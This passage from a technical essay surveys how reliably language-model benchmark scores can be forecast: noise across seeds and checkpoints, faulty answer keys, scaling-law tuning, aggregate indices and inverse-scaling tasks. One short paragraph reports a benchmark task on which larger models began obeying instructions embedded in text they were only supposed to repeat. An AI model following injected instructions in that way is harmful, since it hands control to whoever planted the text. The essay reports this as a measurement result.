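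Researchers rarely have enough compute to repeat a large run and measure its seed noise, but they can evaluate the run's checkpoints without further training. Heineman and colleagues therefore tested whether checkpoint noise could substitute for noise from initial weights and data order. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the last few checkpoints also tended to vary more across initial weights (R² of 0.82) and data orders (0.86). Checkpoint noise is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but it may differ in size from seed noise because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training.

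On some tasks, a model learns the skill with some random seeds but not with others. The scores then form two separate groups, and a standard deviation describes their spread poorly.

### Errors in the answer key

Sampling error shrinks as a benchmark grows, but the effect of wrong answer keys does not. If the key is wrong on a fraction e of free-response questions, even a perfect model scores only 1 − e. A model that solves half of the questions correctly also loses points, scoring only 29% if a random 42% of the keys are wrong.

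FrontierMath shows how long such errors can go unnoticed. It contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians and published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most are in Tiers 1 to 3, and the hardest are in Tier 4. The estimated share of faulty problems was 7% at the original release. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used 10%, to be cautious, in estimating how much of the benchmark current models could ever solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

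If each of these errors had made a problem impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 58% on the original version. The true limit was probably a little higher, because a faulty problem can still have a key that matches the expected answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the corrected version but rank similarly. This would be expected if the errors lowered all models' scores by about the same amount. A faulty key can therefore have little effect on comparisons between models and still make a forecast of their scores badly wrong.

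In October 2025, Epoch found that models had solved 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems in at least one run, and estimated that further attempts would not raise this above 70%. It attributed the remaining 30% to errors (10%) and problems beyond the models' ability (20%). The later audit left 57% of the original Tier 1–3 problems unchanged. These may not be the same problems the models had solved, but much of the supposed gap in ability may have been due to faulty questions. Epoch also projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026, but 70% may have been impossible for any model on the original ones.

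Errors in multiple-choice answer keys distort scores in a different way. A weak model can score a point by making the same mistake as the key, then lose it when it improves enough to answer correctly.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

How much noise a developer can tolerate depends on how far apart the models' scores are. A deviation of 1 point hardly matters if good and bad recipes differ by 20 points, but it hides a difference of half a point. Heineman and colleagues put the two together in a signal-to-noise ratio:

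signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoints / their mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is the spread in final scores among models trained with similar compute, for example on different data. Dividing by the mean makes scores in different units comparable. On ARC Challenge, the signal-to-noise ratio was 6.6 for models with 1 billion parameters, so the best and worst of 25 models were roughly 6.6 standard deviations of the noise apart.

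A ratio above 1 does not guarantee that a benchmark can distinguish between models. If 25 equally good models differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, their highest and lowest scores would still be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. By this measure, accuracy on GSM8K (1.2) and on MATH, a set of competition problems (1.9), contained no usable signal at that scale. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was barely above the noise level at 4.2.

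Madaan and colleagues had earlier used the same name for a simpler ratio, the mean score of one recipe divided by its standard deviation across seeds. This ratio was far higher for probability-based scores than for accuracy, for example 382 against 46 on ARC Challenge. But much of that difference arises because the mean includes the roughly 0.25 that a model with no knowledge would get on either score, and the probability-based score had risen only to 0.268. Counting only the part above 0.25, the ratios are about 26 and 17, and on HellaSwag accuracy has the higher ratio. Heineman and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the spread between different models, and they found that noise alone was a poor indicator of whether a benchmark was useful for choosing between recipes.

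They tested how noise relates to accuracy in two kinds of prediction. In the first, they used small models trained on 25 different bodies of text to predict which text in each pair would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in the fraction of pairs they ranked correctly. In the second, they fitted curves to small models' scores to predict those of OLMo 2 13B, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters. Noise in the large model's last 30 checkpoints accounted for 43% of the variation in prediction error across 30 tasks. Noise therefore explains a good part of why some tasks are hard to forecast, but more than half of the differences between tasks in the second test have other causes.

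Noise in the large model's score also limits how much we can learn from a single successful forecast. If the score moves by 1 point from checkpoint to checkpoint, a forecast that comes within 0.2 points was partly lucky. Heineman and colleagues found four tasks with similar forecast errors of 2 to 3% but very different noise. We can use the error to judge the fitted curve only on the less noisy tasks.

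### Three ways to reduce the noise

The most effective remedy Heineman and colleagues tried was to score by likelihood instead of accuracy. They divided the negative log probability of the correct answer, in bits, by the answer's length in bytes. The resulting score, bits per byte, does not depend on the wrong options and can improve long before a model answers any questions correctly.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte |
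|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |

Here, the ranking of 150-million-parameter models is used to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter ones. On GSM8K and MATH, predictions based on the usual score were no better than chance, as the low ratios would suggest. Using bits per byte instead improved predictions on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

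Extrapolation error fell on 73% of the benchmarks. It fell from 11.9% to 1.9% on MATH but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. These percentages also make the method look better than it is, because each measures the error in predicting a score in that score's own units. A developer who predicts bits per byte to within 2% still has to convert that prediction into the fraction of problems the model will solve. The rankings also used bits per byte for both the small and the large models, so the results show that the order of likelihoods is stable but don't show that it always matches the order of accuracies.

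Averaging checkpoints takes less compute and helps less. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last several checkpoints instead of using only the final one, again scoring in bits per byte. Averaging checkpoint scores for the small models used in the fit lowered the extrapolation error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, but it stayed at 8.4% on ARC Challenge and rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. Where averaging left the error unchanged, noise between the small models' checkpoints was evidently not its main cause. Averaging also can't correct for an unlucky seed, since all the checkpoints come from the same run.

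The remaining remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. The best 16 subjects contain far fewer questions than the full test, but they had a higher ratio and improved the accuracy of recipe rankings by 2.6 percentage points. Adding questions lowers the sampling error, but some of the added questions may not separate the models.

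Heineman and colleagues suspect that noisy subjects are often badly made. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would put about 7 there. A selection of 16 subjects is also a different test from the full 57, so a better forecast of the selection may not mean a better forecast of the full test. Madaan and colleagues had less success with single questions. The methods they borrowed from human testing, including item response theory, which models the difficulty of each question, did little to reduce variance.

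### Badly tuned small models

The losses of small runs can also be unreliable. Before training, a developer chooses hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). A scaling law describes the loss of well-tuned models, so if the settings are poor, the measured loss is too high. Repeating the run with another seed does not reveal the mistake.

In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a reliable loss law requires. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, using the best runs from a random search over settings, and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the losses were too irregular to fit one. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices, such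 as how to count parameters, mattered much less.

Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 72% chance of missing that range on the smaller model and a 27% chance on the larger one. That range is wide. With about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is almost 0.3 nats per token, which is more than the loss falls from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters in the worked example of the scaling law.

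Lourie and colleagues also estimated that after M random hyperparameter settings, the expected distance from the best loss is proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Halving this distance takes four times as many runs when γ is four, but only 1.4 times as many when γ is one. They found that γ falls towards one as models grow, so a large model is much easier to tune than a small one.

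With data scaled in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, so small models can be tuned thoroughly. But thorough tuning doesn't remove all of the uncertainty. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor differed widely.

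These results come from very small models, and developers who fit scaling laws to larger ones should need fewer settings. Still, the results suggest that some reported failures of these laws at small scale were due to poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues add that this problem carries over from loss forecasts to forecasts of task scores and becomes worse there.

### How a steep curve enlarges a small error

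The following curve, with made-up numbers, converts loss into accuracy on a four-option test:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is 62.5%, halfway between chance level and a perfect score. Near L₀, accuracy changes by 0.75 × 20 / 4 = 3.75 per nat of loss, so an error of 0.02 nats in the loss moves the predicted accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points. The same error has much less effect further from L₀.

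| Loss relative to L₀ | Accuracy | Gain if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 above | 26.3% | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 above | 33.9% | 3.7 points |
| equal | 62.5% | 7.4 points |
| 0.1 below | 91.1% | 2.7 points |
| 0.2 below | 98.7% | 0.4 points |

Accuracy goes from a tenth to nine tenths of its climb as the loss falls by 0.22 nats. In the worked example, the loss falls by somewhat less than that between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, a hundredfold increase in compute. At a loss of 2, an error of 0.02 is 1%, about the average error of the loss forecasts on the Hoffmann runs when the fit used only the smaller models. The Delphi forecast, with an error of 0.2%, would miss the accuracy at the midpoint by only about 1.5 points. An error of 0.02 in L₀ has the same effect as an equal error in the loss, and the developer has to estimate L₀ from the noisy scores of small models.

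A single poorly tuned run can cause an error of this size. If poor settings had raised the smallest model's loss by 0.1 in the worked example, the same extrapolation would have predicted a loss of 1.973 for the largest model, whose true loss was 1.955. If the largest model is at the midpoint of the illustrative curve, the forecast would be 56% instead of 62.5%, even though the poorly tuned model used only a millionth of the largest model's compute.

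### Small models near chance level

At the flat end of the curve, small errors in loss hardly change the predicted score, but the scores there contain almost no information about how accuracy will change as loss falls further. Suppose the largest model trained so far has a loss of 2.53, like the 1-billion-parameter model in the worked example, and the midpoint L₀ is either 2.2 or 2.0. The illustrative curve gives this model an accuracy of 25.1% if L₀ is 2.2 and 25.0% if it is 2.0. For the 10-billion-parameter model, which has a loss of 2.131, the corresponding predictions are 85% and 30%.

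To tell the two curves apart using the small model's score, a developer would have to detect a difference of 0.1 points. The test would need about 750,000 questions for that difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, variation between seeds could easily hide it, since the deviation across seeds was 0.57 points on MMLU with option letters. Adding smaller models to the fit would not help, because their scores are even closer to 25%. In such a fit, noise in the scores and the developer's assumptions about the curve's shape determine the forecast.

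Madaan and colleagues measured how consistently the MMLU scores of their ten models rose during training, on a scale where 1 is a steady rise and 0 is no trend. The value was 0.09 when they scored option letters and 0.95 when they scored full answers. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its option-letter score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The probability of the correct letter jumped at the same point, so a continuous score would not have given earlier warning. They recommend full-answer scoring for small-scale experiments, partly because scores in the two formats have a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. This correlation helps developers choose between training recipes, but they can't use it to predict when the option-letter score will rise above chance.

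## Averages over many tasks compared with single tasks

Developers often summarise a model by its average score over a set of benchmarks. This average usually follows a smoother curve than the individual scores, and in studies from 2024, forecasts of the average were much more accurate than forecasts for single tasks. But the average doesn't show how well the model does on each task, which a developer may also want to know.

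### Why an average is smoother

Part of the smoothness comes from random errors cancelling. If the scores on n tasks have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. An error of 2 points on each of 20 tasks becomes an error of 0.45 points in the average. Errors that the tasks share cancel much less. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

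σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If errors on different tasks have a correlation of 0.2, the error in the same example is 0.98 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 0.89. An unlucky seed or a wrong loss forecast can cause such shared errors.

An average would be smoother even without noise, because tasks, like the questions within a benchmark, improve at different scales. Suppose each of ten tasks jumps from 0 to 100%, the first after one doubling of compute, the second after two, and so on. Each task's curve is a step, but the average rises by 10 points per doubling. A developer who has trained models up to the fifth doubling has seen averages of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and correctly predicts 60% for the sixth.

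The developer can't tell from the same results which task will jump next, because all five remaining tasks have scored 0 on every model so far. Suppose the developer spreads the expected gain equally, predicting 20% for each task, and one task then jumps to 100% while the other four stay at 0. The forecast of the average is exact, but the forecasts for single tasks are 80 points too low for one and 20 points too high for each of the other four, a mean absolute error of 32 points.

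The average rises gradually only because the tasks jump at different scales. If four of the ten tasks depend on one skill and jump together, the average rises by 40 points in a single doubling, with no sign of this in the earlier averages.

### Two early comparisons

In 2024, two studies measured how much better forecasts of averages were. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three bodies of text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They varied the number of tokens per parameter from 5 to 640, because developers often train a small model for longer than is most efficient in order to have one that is cheap to run. They then related the average error rate over a set of tasks to the validation loss L on C4:

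Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. The same reduction in loss lowers the error rate more when the loss is already low. With the made-up values ε = 0.9, k = 3 and γ = 0.8, reducing the loss from 4 to 3 nats lowers the error rate from 78% to 63%, and reducing it from 3 to 2 nats lowers it to 29%.

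Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, then used a second curve to convert the loss into an error rate. They fitted the three constants of that second curve to only six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The model whose error rates they predicted had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, so the extrapolation gap was about 24. The table shows how far each prediction missed, as a percentage of the measured error rate.

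| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

ARC Easy is the easier companion to ARC Challenge, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The HellaSwag forecasts were useless for two of the three training texts. The 7-billion-parameter models in the seed study by Madaan and colleagues got about 30% of HellaSwag wrong. At that error rate, a forecast that misses by 80% is off by 24 percentage points.

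The forecasts of the average were good, but the smallest errors in the last column were partly luck. One of the 17 tasks, Novel Concepts, has just 32 questions, so changing one answer on it moves the average by 0.18 points, more than the RedPajama forecast's error of less than 0.05 points. The result also depended heavily on the largest model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which widened the gap to about 280, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had predicted the loss of the same large model to within 0.7% across a gap of that size, so even the average was much harder to forecast than the loss.

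The choice of tasks may also have helped. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance. This excluded tasks, such as MMLU, on which the small runs provided almost no information. When they changed the threshold, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed below 10% until they required 40 points above chance, when few tasks were left. The error was below 3% with all 46 tasks in their collection, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a task on which every model is guessing adds a nearly constant, easily predicted number to the average.

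Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, compared existing models from eleven architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute, Owen predicted the aggregate score on BIG-Bench Hard with an average error of 6 percentage points. For individual tasks in BIG-Bench, the larger collection that BIG-Bench Hard comes from, the average error was 18 points, though the predictions were still clearly better than chance.

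An error of 6 points over a tenfold gap is far worse than the error Gadre and colleagues had over a 24-fold gap. One likely reason is that Owen's models came from different developers. If one developer uses compute more efficiently than the others, its models score above the curve on most tasks, and averaging over tasks does not remove this shared error.

### How many single tasks follow a smooth curve

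Gadre and colleagues published their results for all 46 tasks, and Lourie and colleagues used them in a 2025 paper to examine each task separately. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed the curve above, that is, if it formed a straight line after they transformed the loss. The 18 tasks that met this criterion are the 39% already mentioned. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five classes.

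| Class | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but the points scatter widely around the trend |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then climbs steeply along an S-shaped curve |

Inverse curves can appear when larger models pick up a misleading pattern, and breakthrough curves when a skill needs several parts to work together. Noisy and trendless curves are harder to interpret because the test itself may be the cause. At least 13 of the 46 tasks have fewer than 250 questions, and a score of 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, enough to hide a modest trend. Some tasks may look trendless because all the models were too weak to do them. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion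 tokens, and a benchmark on which it scored at chance might show a clear trend among larger models.

Lourie and colleagues classified the shape of each curve using all the models. They did not test whether the small models' results could predict the large models' results, so predictability under this definition also differs from forecast accuracy. For example, a breakthrough task counts as unpredictable even though a developer whose models have already reached the steep part could fit an S-shaped curve to it.

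The classes also depend on how the experimenters set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those from DataDecide, another collection of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten tasks that the collections shared showed different trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first collection but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both, but the amount of noise and the shape of the curve differed. The two groups used different prompts, model architectures and, for CommonsenseQA, numbers of answer options.

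The testing software that Gadre and colleagues used had incorrect answers in its copy of SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and at least some of their experiments ran on the faulty version. Lourie and colleagues noticed the error and excluded SIQA. Incorrect answer keys can make a task look like a case of inverse scaling.

Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, the 95% interval around 39% would run from about 25% to 53%. They are not a random sample, and the collection includes MMLU and HellaSwag twice each, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The 39% figure is good evidence that irregular curves were common among small models in a typical set of benchmarks, but it doesn't reliably show what share of tasks a developer could forecast today.

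Later results on single tasks are mixed. In the Apple experiments, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula, which predicts accuracy directly from compute, to each of twelve benchmarks separately. Its predictions missed by 2.0 points on average, with misses ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. These forecasts were much more accurate than the 2024 forecasts for single tasks, but they extrapolated over a shorter gap and used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

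In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found larger errors when they used a separate logistic curve for each of 66 tasks to convert loss into accuracy. The curves missed by 3.56 points on average, and none of this error came from predicting the loss, because the researchers used the model's true loss at each point. They also calculated the error of a trivial forecast that always repeats a task's average score in the training data.

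| Benchmark | Logistic curve, mean absolute error | Trivial forecast, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 7.0 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, knowing the exact loss helped very little, partly because Hu and colleagues also tested the curves on model families and architectures not used in the fit. Errors on these were about four times as large as on new seeds of the original models. A developer who extrapolates a single recipe should therefore do better than the table suggests.

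### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 falls between a forecast for many tasks and a forecast for one, because it predicts an average over selected problems from a single benchmark, HumanEval. OpenAI registered this forecast before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The pass rate on a problem is the fraction of a model's attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over the problems in a group, and fitted a power law in compute:

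−mean(ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Estimating a very low pass rate even roughly takes many attempts, tens of thousands if a model solves the problem once in 10,000. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups of about 25, based on how well the smaller models had done.

The report shows the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also warns that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale. So the group averages followed a power law across a thousandfold gap in compute, even though some individual problems may not have. This is one of the longest successful extrapolations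 of a task score, but it covers only one training run, and the report gives no numerical error for any group.

OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate, which also differs from the average pass rate that developers usually publish. Taking the logarithm gives extra weight to hard problems, because an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time has a mean log pass rate of −2.36, the same as a model with pass rates of 50% and 1.8%. But their average pass rates are 45.5% and 25.9%, so even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate is compatible with a wide range of average pass rates.

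### What an average can hide

An average is useful for decisions about a whole model, such as whether a larger run is worth its cost or which of several runs looks best. Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by predicted average error, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by measured average error. The average is much less useful to a developer who needs a model for one purpose or must check it for one danger.

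An average can rise even when some tasks get worse. If nine tasks gain 3 points each and the tenth loses 17, the average rises by 1 point. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average for the 46-task collection to within 3%, even though Lourie and colleagues found that some of those tasks got worse with scale.

The same is true of sudden gains. Suppose one of the 46 tasks tested whether a model can break into a computer network, and the score on it went from 0 to 100%. The average would rise by about 2.2 points, the same as if every task had improved by that amount. A safety team would need to respond very differently to these two changes. If the collection had no such task, the gain would not affect the average.

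The average also depends on how its designers weight the tasks. Gadre and colleagues gave each task equal weight, so one question in Novel Concepts, which has 32, counted as much as 635 questions in QA WikiData, a factual test. If they had weighted every question equally across the 46 tasks, BBQ, a test of social bias, would have made up about a quarter of the total instead of 2.2%. Both choices are valid, but they produce different curves from the same models, and one may be much smoother.

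Similar choices affect summaries of forecasting errors. Hu and colleagues count nine benchmarks and each of the 57 MMLU subjects as separate tasks, for a total of 66. The logistic curves' average error of 3.56 points therefore comes almost entirely from MMLU. Counting MMLU as one of ten benchmarks changes this average little, because the other nine have a similar average error. The same change lowers the average error of the neural network that Hu and colleagues propose from about 2.0 to 1.8 points.

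### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known aggregate in 2026 is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI publishes and updates. It solves a practical problem with simple averages, which is that no two developers test their models on the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model m a single capability C_m, each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that

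score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. With a slope of 2, a model one unit better scores 88% and a model one unit worse scores 12%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but two models that were never given the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models with shared benchmarks connect them.

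The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index uses each model's best score across different settings on each benchmark, and that it has a correlation of 0.93 with Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. The index therefore seems to capture something users recognise as general ability. It measures models after post-training rather than base models.

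The record score on this index has risen steadily. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. The last of these models, Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026 and scored 162.5, close to the line's value of 162.0 for that date. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, the 90% prediction interval runs from 166 to 176, a range equal to about nine months of progress.

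This trend is plotted against release date, and the models come from several companies that used different data, architectures, amounts of compute and post-training methods. It will continue only if the industry as a whole keeps improving all of these at about the same combined rate. A developer can't use it to predict what ten times the compute would do for a particular training recipe, because compute isn't a variable in the calculation. Ho and colleagues point out that this kind of extrapolation leaves out whatever is driving the trend and could fail if progress slowed.

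The trend has already changed once. Epoch's line for models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 gives about 144, more than 18 points below Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's earlier report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested several measures of capability and found that progress on the ECI and some of the others sped up when reasoning models arrived. That change came from a new way of training and running models, so a scaling law fitted to earlier pretraining runs would not have predicted it either.

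Predicting a single benchmark score from the index brings back the errors that averaging removed. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index values explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, even though those same scores were used to fit them. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company can specialise in this way without changing its place on the index, because a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another.

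Another error affects the hardest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them at first, and those scores give little information about how difficult the benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, a forecaster who predicted the index correctly and used it to predict scores on a new benchmark would still expect progress later than it happens.

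## Tasks where scores fall, turn or jump as models grow

Lourie and colleagues found inverse, nonmonotonic and breakthrough curves, in which scores fall, change direction or jump as models grow. These curves are hard to extrapolate even when the scores contain little noise. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for each shape, and the mechanism determines what a forecaster can learn about large models from small ones.

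### Why larger models can score lower

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They kept some models private so that entrants could not pick examples that happened to fool one series. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. On every winning task, human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they sampled, so wrong answer keys do not explain the falling scores.

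One winner, NeQA, takes questions from OpenBookQA and inserts "not" after "is", which reverses the right answer. For example, a question asks what a beagle is not a type of and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model that associates beagles with dogs but overlooks the "not" will choose "dog". Small models scored about 50%, apparently because they could not handle the question format. In many series, models trained with more than about 10^22 FLOP scored below 50% because they had learned the association but not how to apply the negation.

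Another winner, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can tell if someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins. On average the bet loses $46.70, so the right answer is no. The prompt first gives ten solved examples, in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model can reproduce all ten answers just by checking whether the person made money, which is easier than working out an expected value. In the test questions the outcome always goes against the odds, so this shortcut always gives the wrong answer. Small models performed at chance, and accuracy fell below 50% at around 10^22 FLOP.

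The same arithmetic describes both tasks. Suppose a model solves a fraction t of the questions properly, uses the shortcut on a fraction d, and guesses between two options on the rest. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 0.5 + (t − d)/2

The numbers in this table are made up.

| Model | Solved properly (t) | Shortcut used (d) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.70 | 20% |
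| Large | 0.90 | 0.05 | 92.5% |

Accuracy depends only on the difference between t and d. The medium model is better at the real task than the small one but scores 30 points lower. A forecaster who sees only the scores can't tell whether the real skill is improving but masked by the shortcut, or still absent.

Some of the other winning tasks contain no easier problem that smaller models might solve in place of the intended one. In Memo Trap, the model must end a well-known saying with a different word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have memorised the usual ending more firmly and tend to write it despite the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues think future performance on such tasks is harder to predict, because more training could strengthen both the memory and the ability to follow the instruction.

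The contest's steepest fall was on Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, where most model series went from near 100% to near 0%. This result is also the hardest to interpret. The correct answer to every question is "yes", so a general shift from answering "yes" to answering "no" could cause the whole drop without any change in the model's reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

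### Scores that recover in larger models

Larger models soon reversed many of these trends. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which had 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks. Training the largest took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, PaLM's score fell at first and then rose. On four it kept falling, and on one it rose throughout.

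The recovery was often small. On NeQA and Memo Trap, the score rose slightly at the largest size but stayed below the smallest model's score. PaLM came in only four sizes, which gives very few points for judging the shape of a curve.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn the shortcut, while the largest can ignore it and do the real task, so t overtakes d in the formula above. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. When they added one solved example to each question, scores on all four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. When they also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, PaLM scored nearly 100% on Modus Tollens at every size.

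The best-known recovery is GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues cite OpenAI results in which accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 then scored 100%. They doubt whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, and it is unclear whether the tested version had been through post-training. The result therefore shows that a better model can solve the task, but not that scale alone was responsible. GPT-4 also did well on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model. This fits the idea that, as models grow, they stop relying on a shortcut more easily than they stop repeating a memorised phrase.

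A score that has been improving can also start to get worse. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. The loss on the correct continuation fell until about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy the pattern, then rose because larger models started to follow the instruction in the sentence.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model uses more computation to answer, rather than as models grow, so it does not settle whether larger models still fail the prize tasks.

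### Opposite trends that cancel

A score can stay flat because two opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such trends in MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, using 56 openly released models. They scored each question as −(1 − s_c)², where s_c is the share of probability the model gives to the correct option, so a perfect score is 0. This works like the Brier score, except that it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

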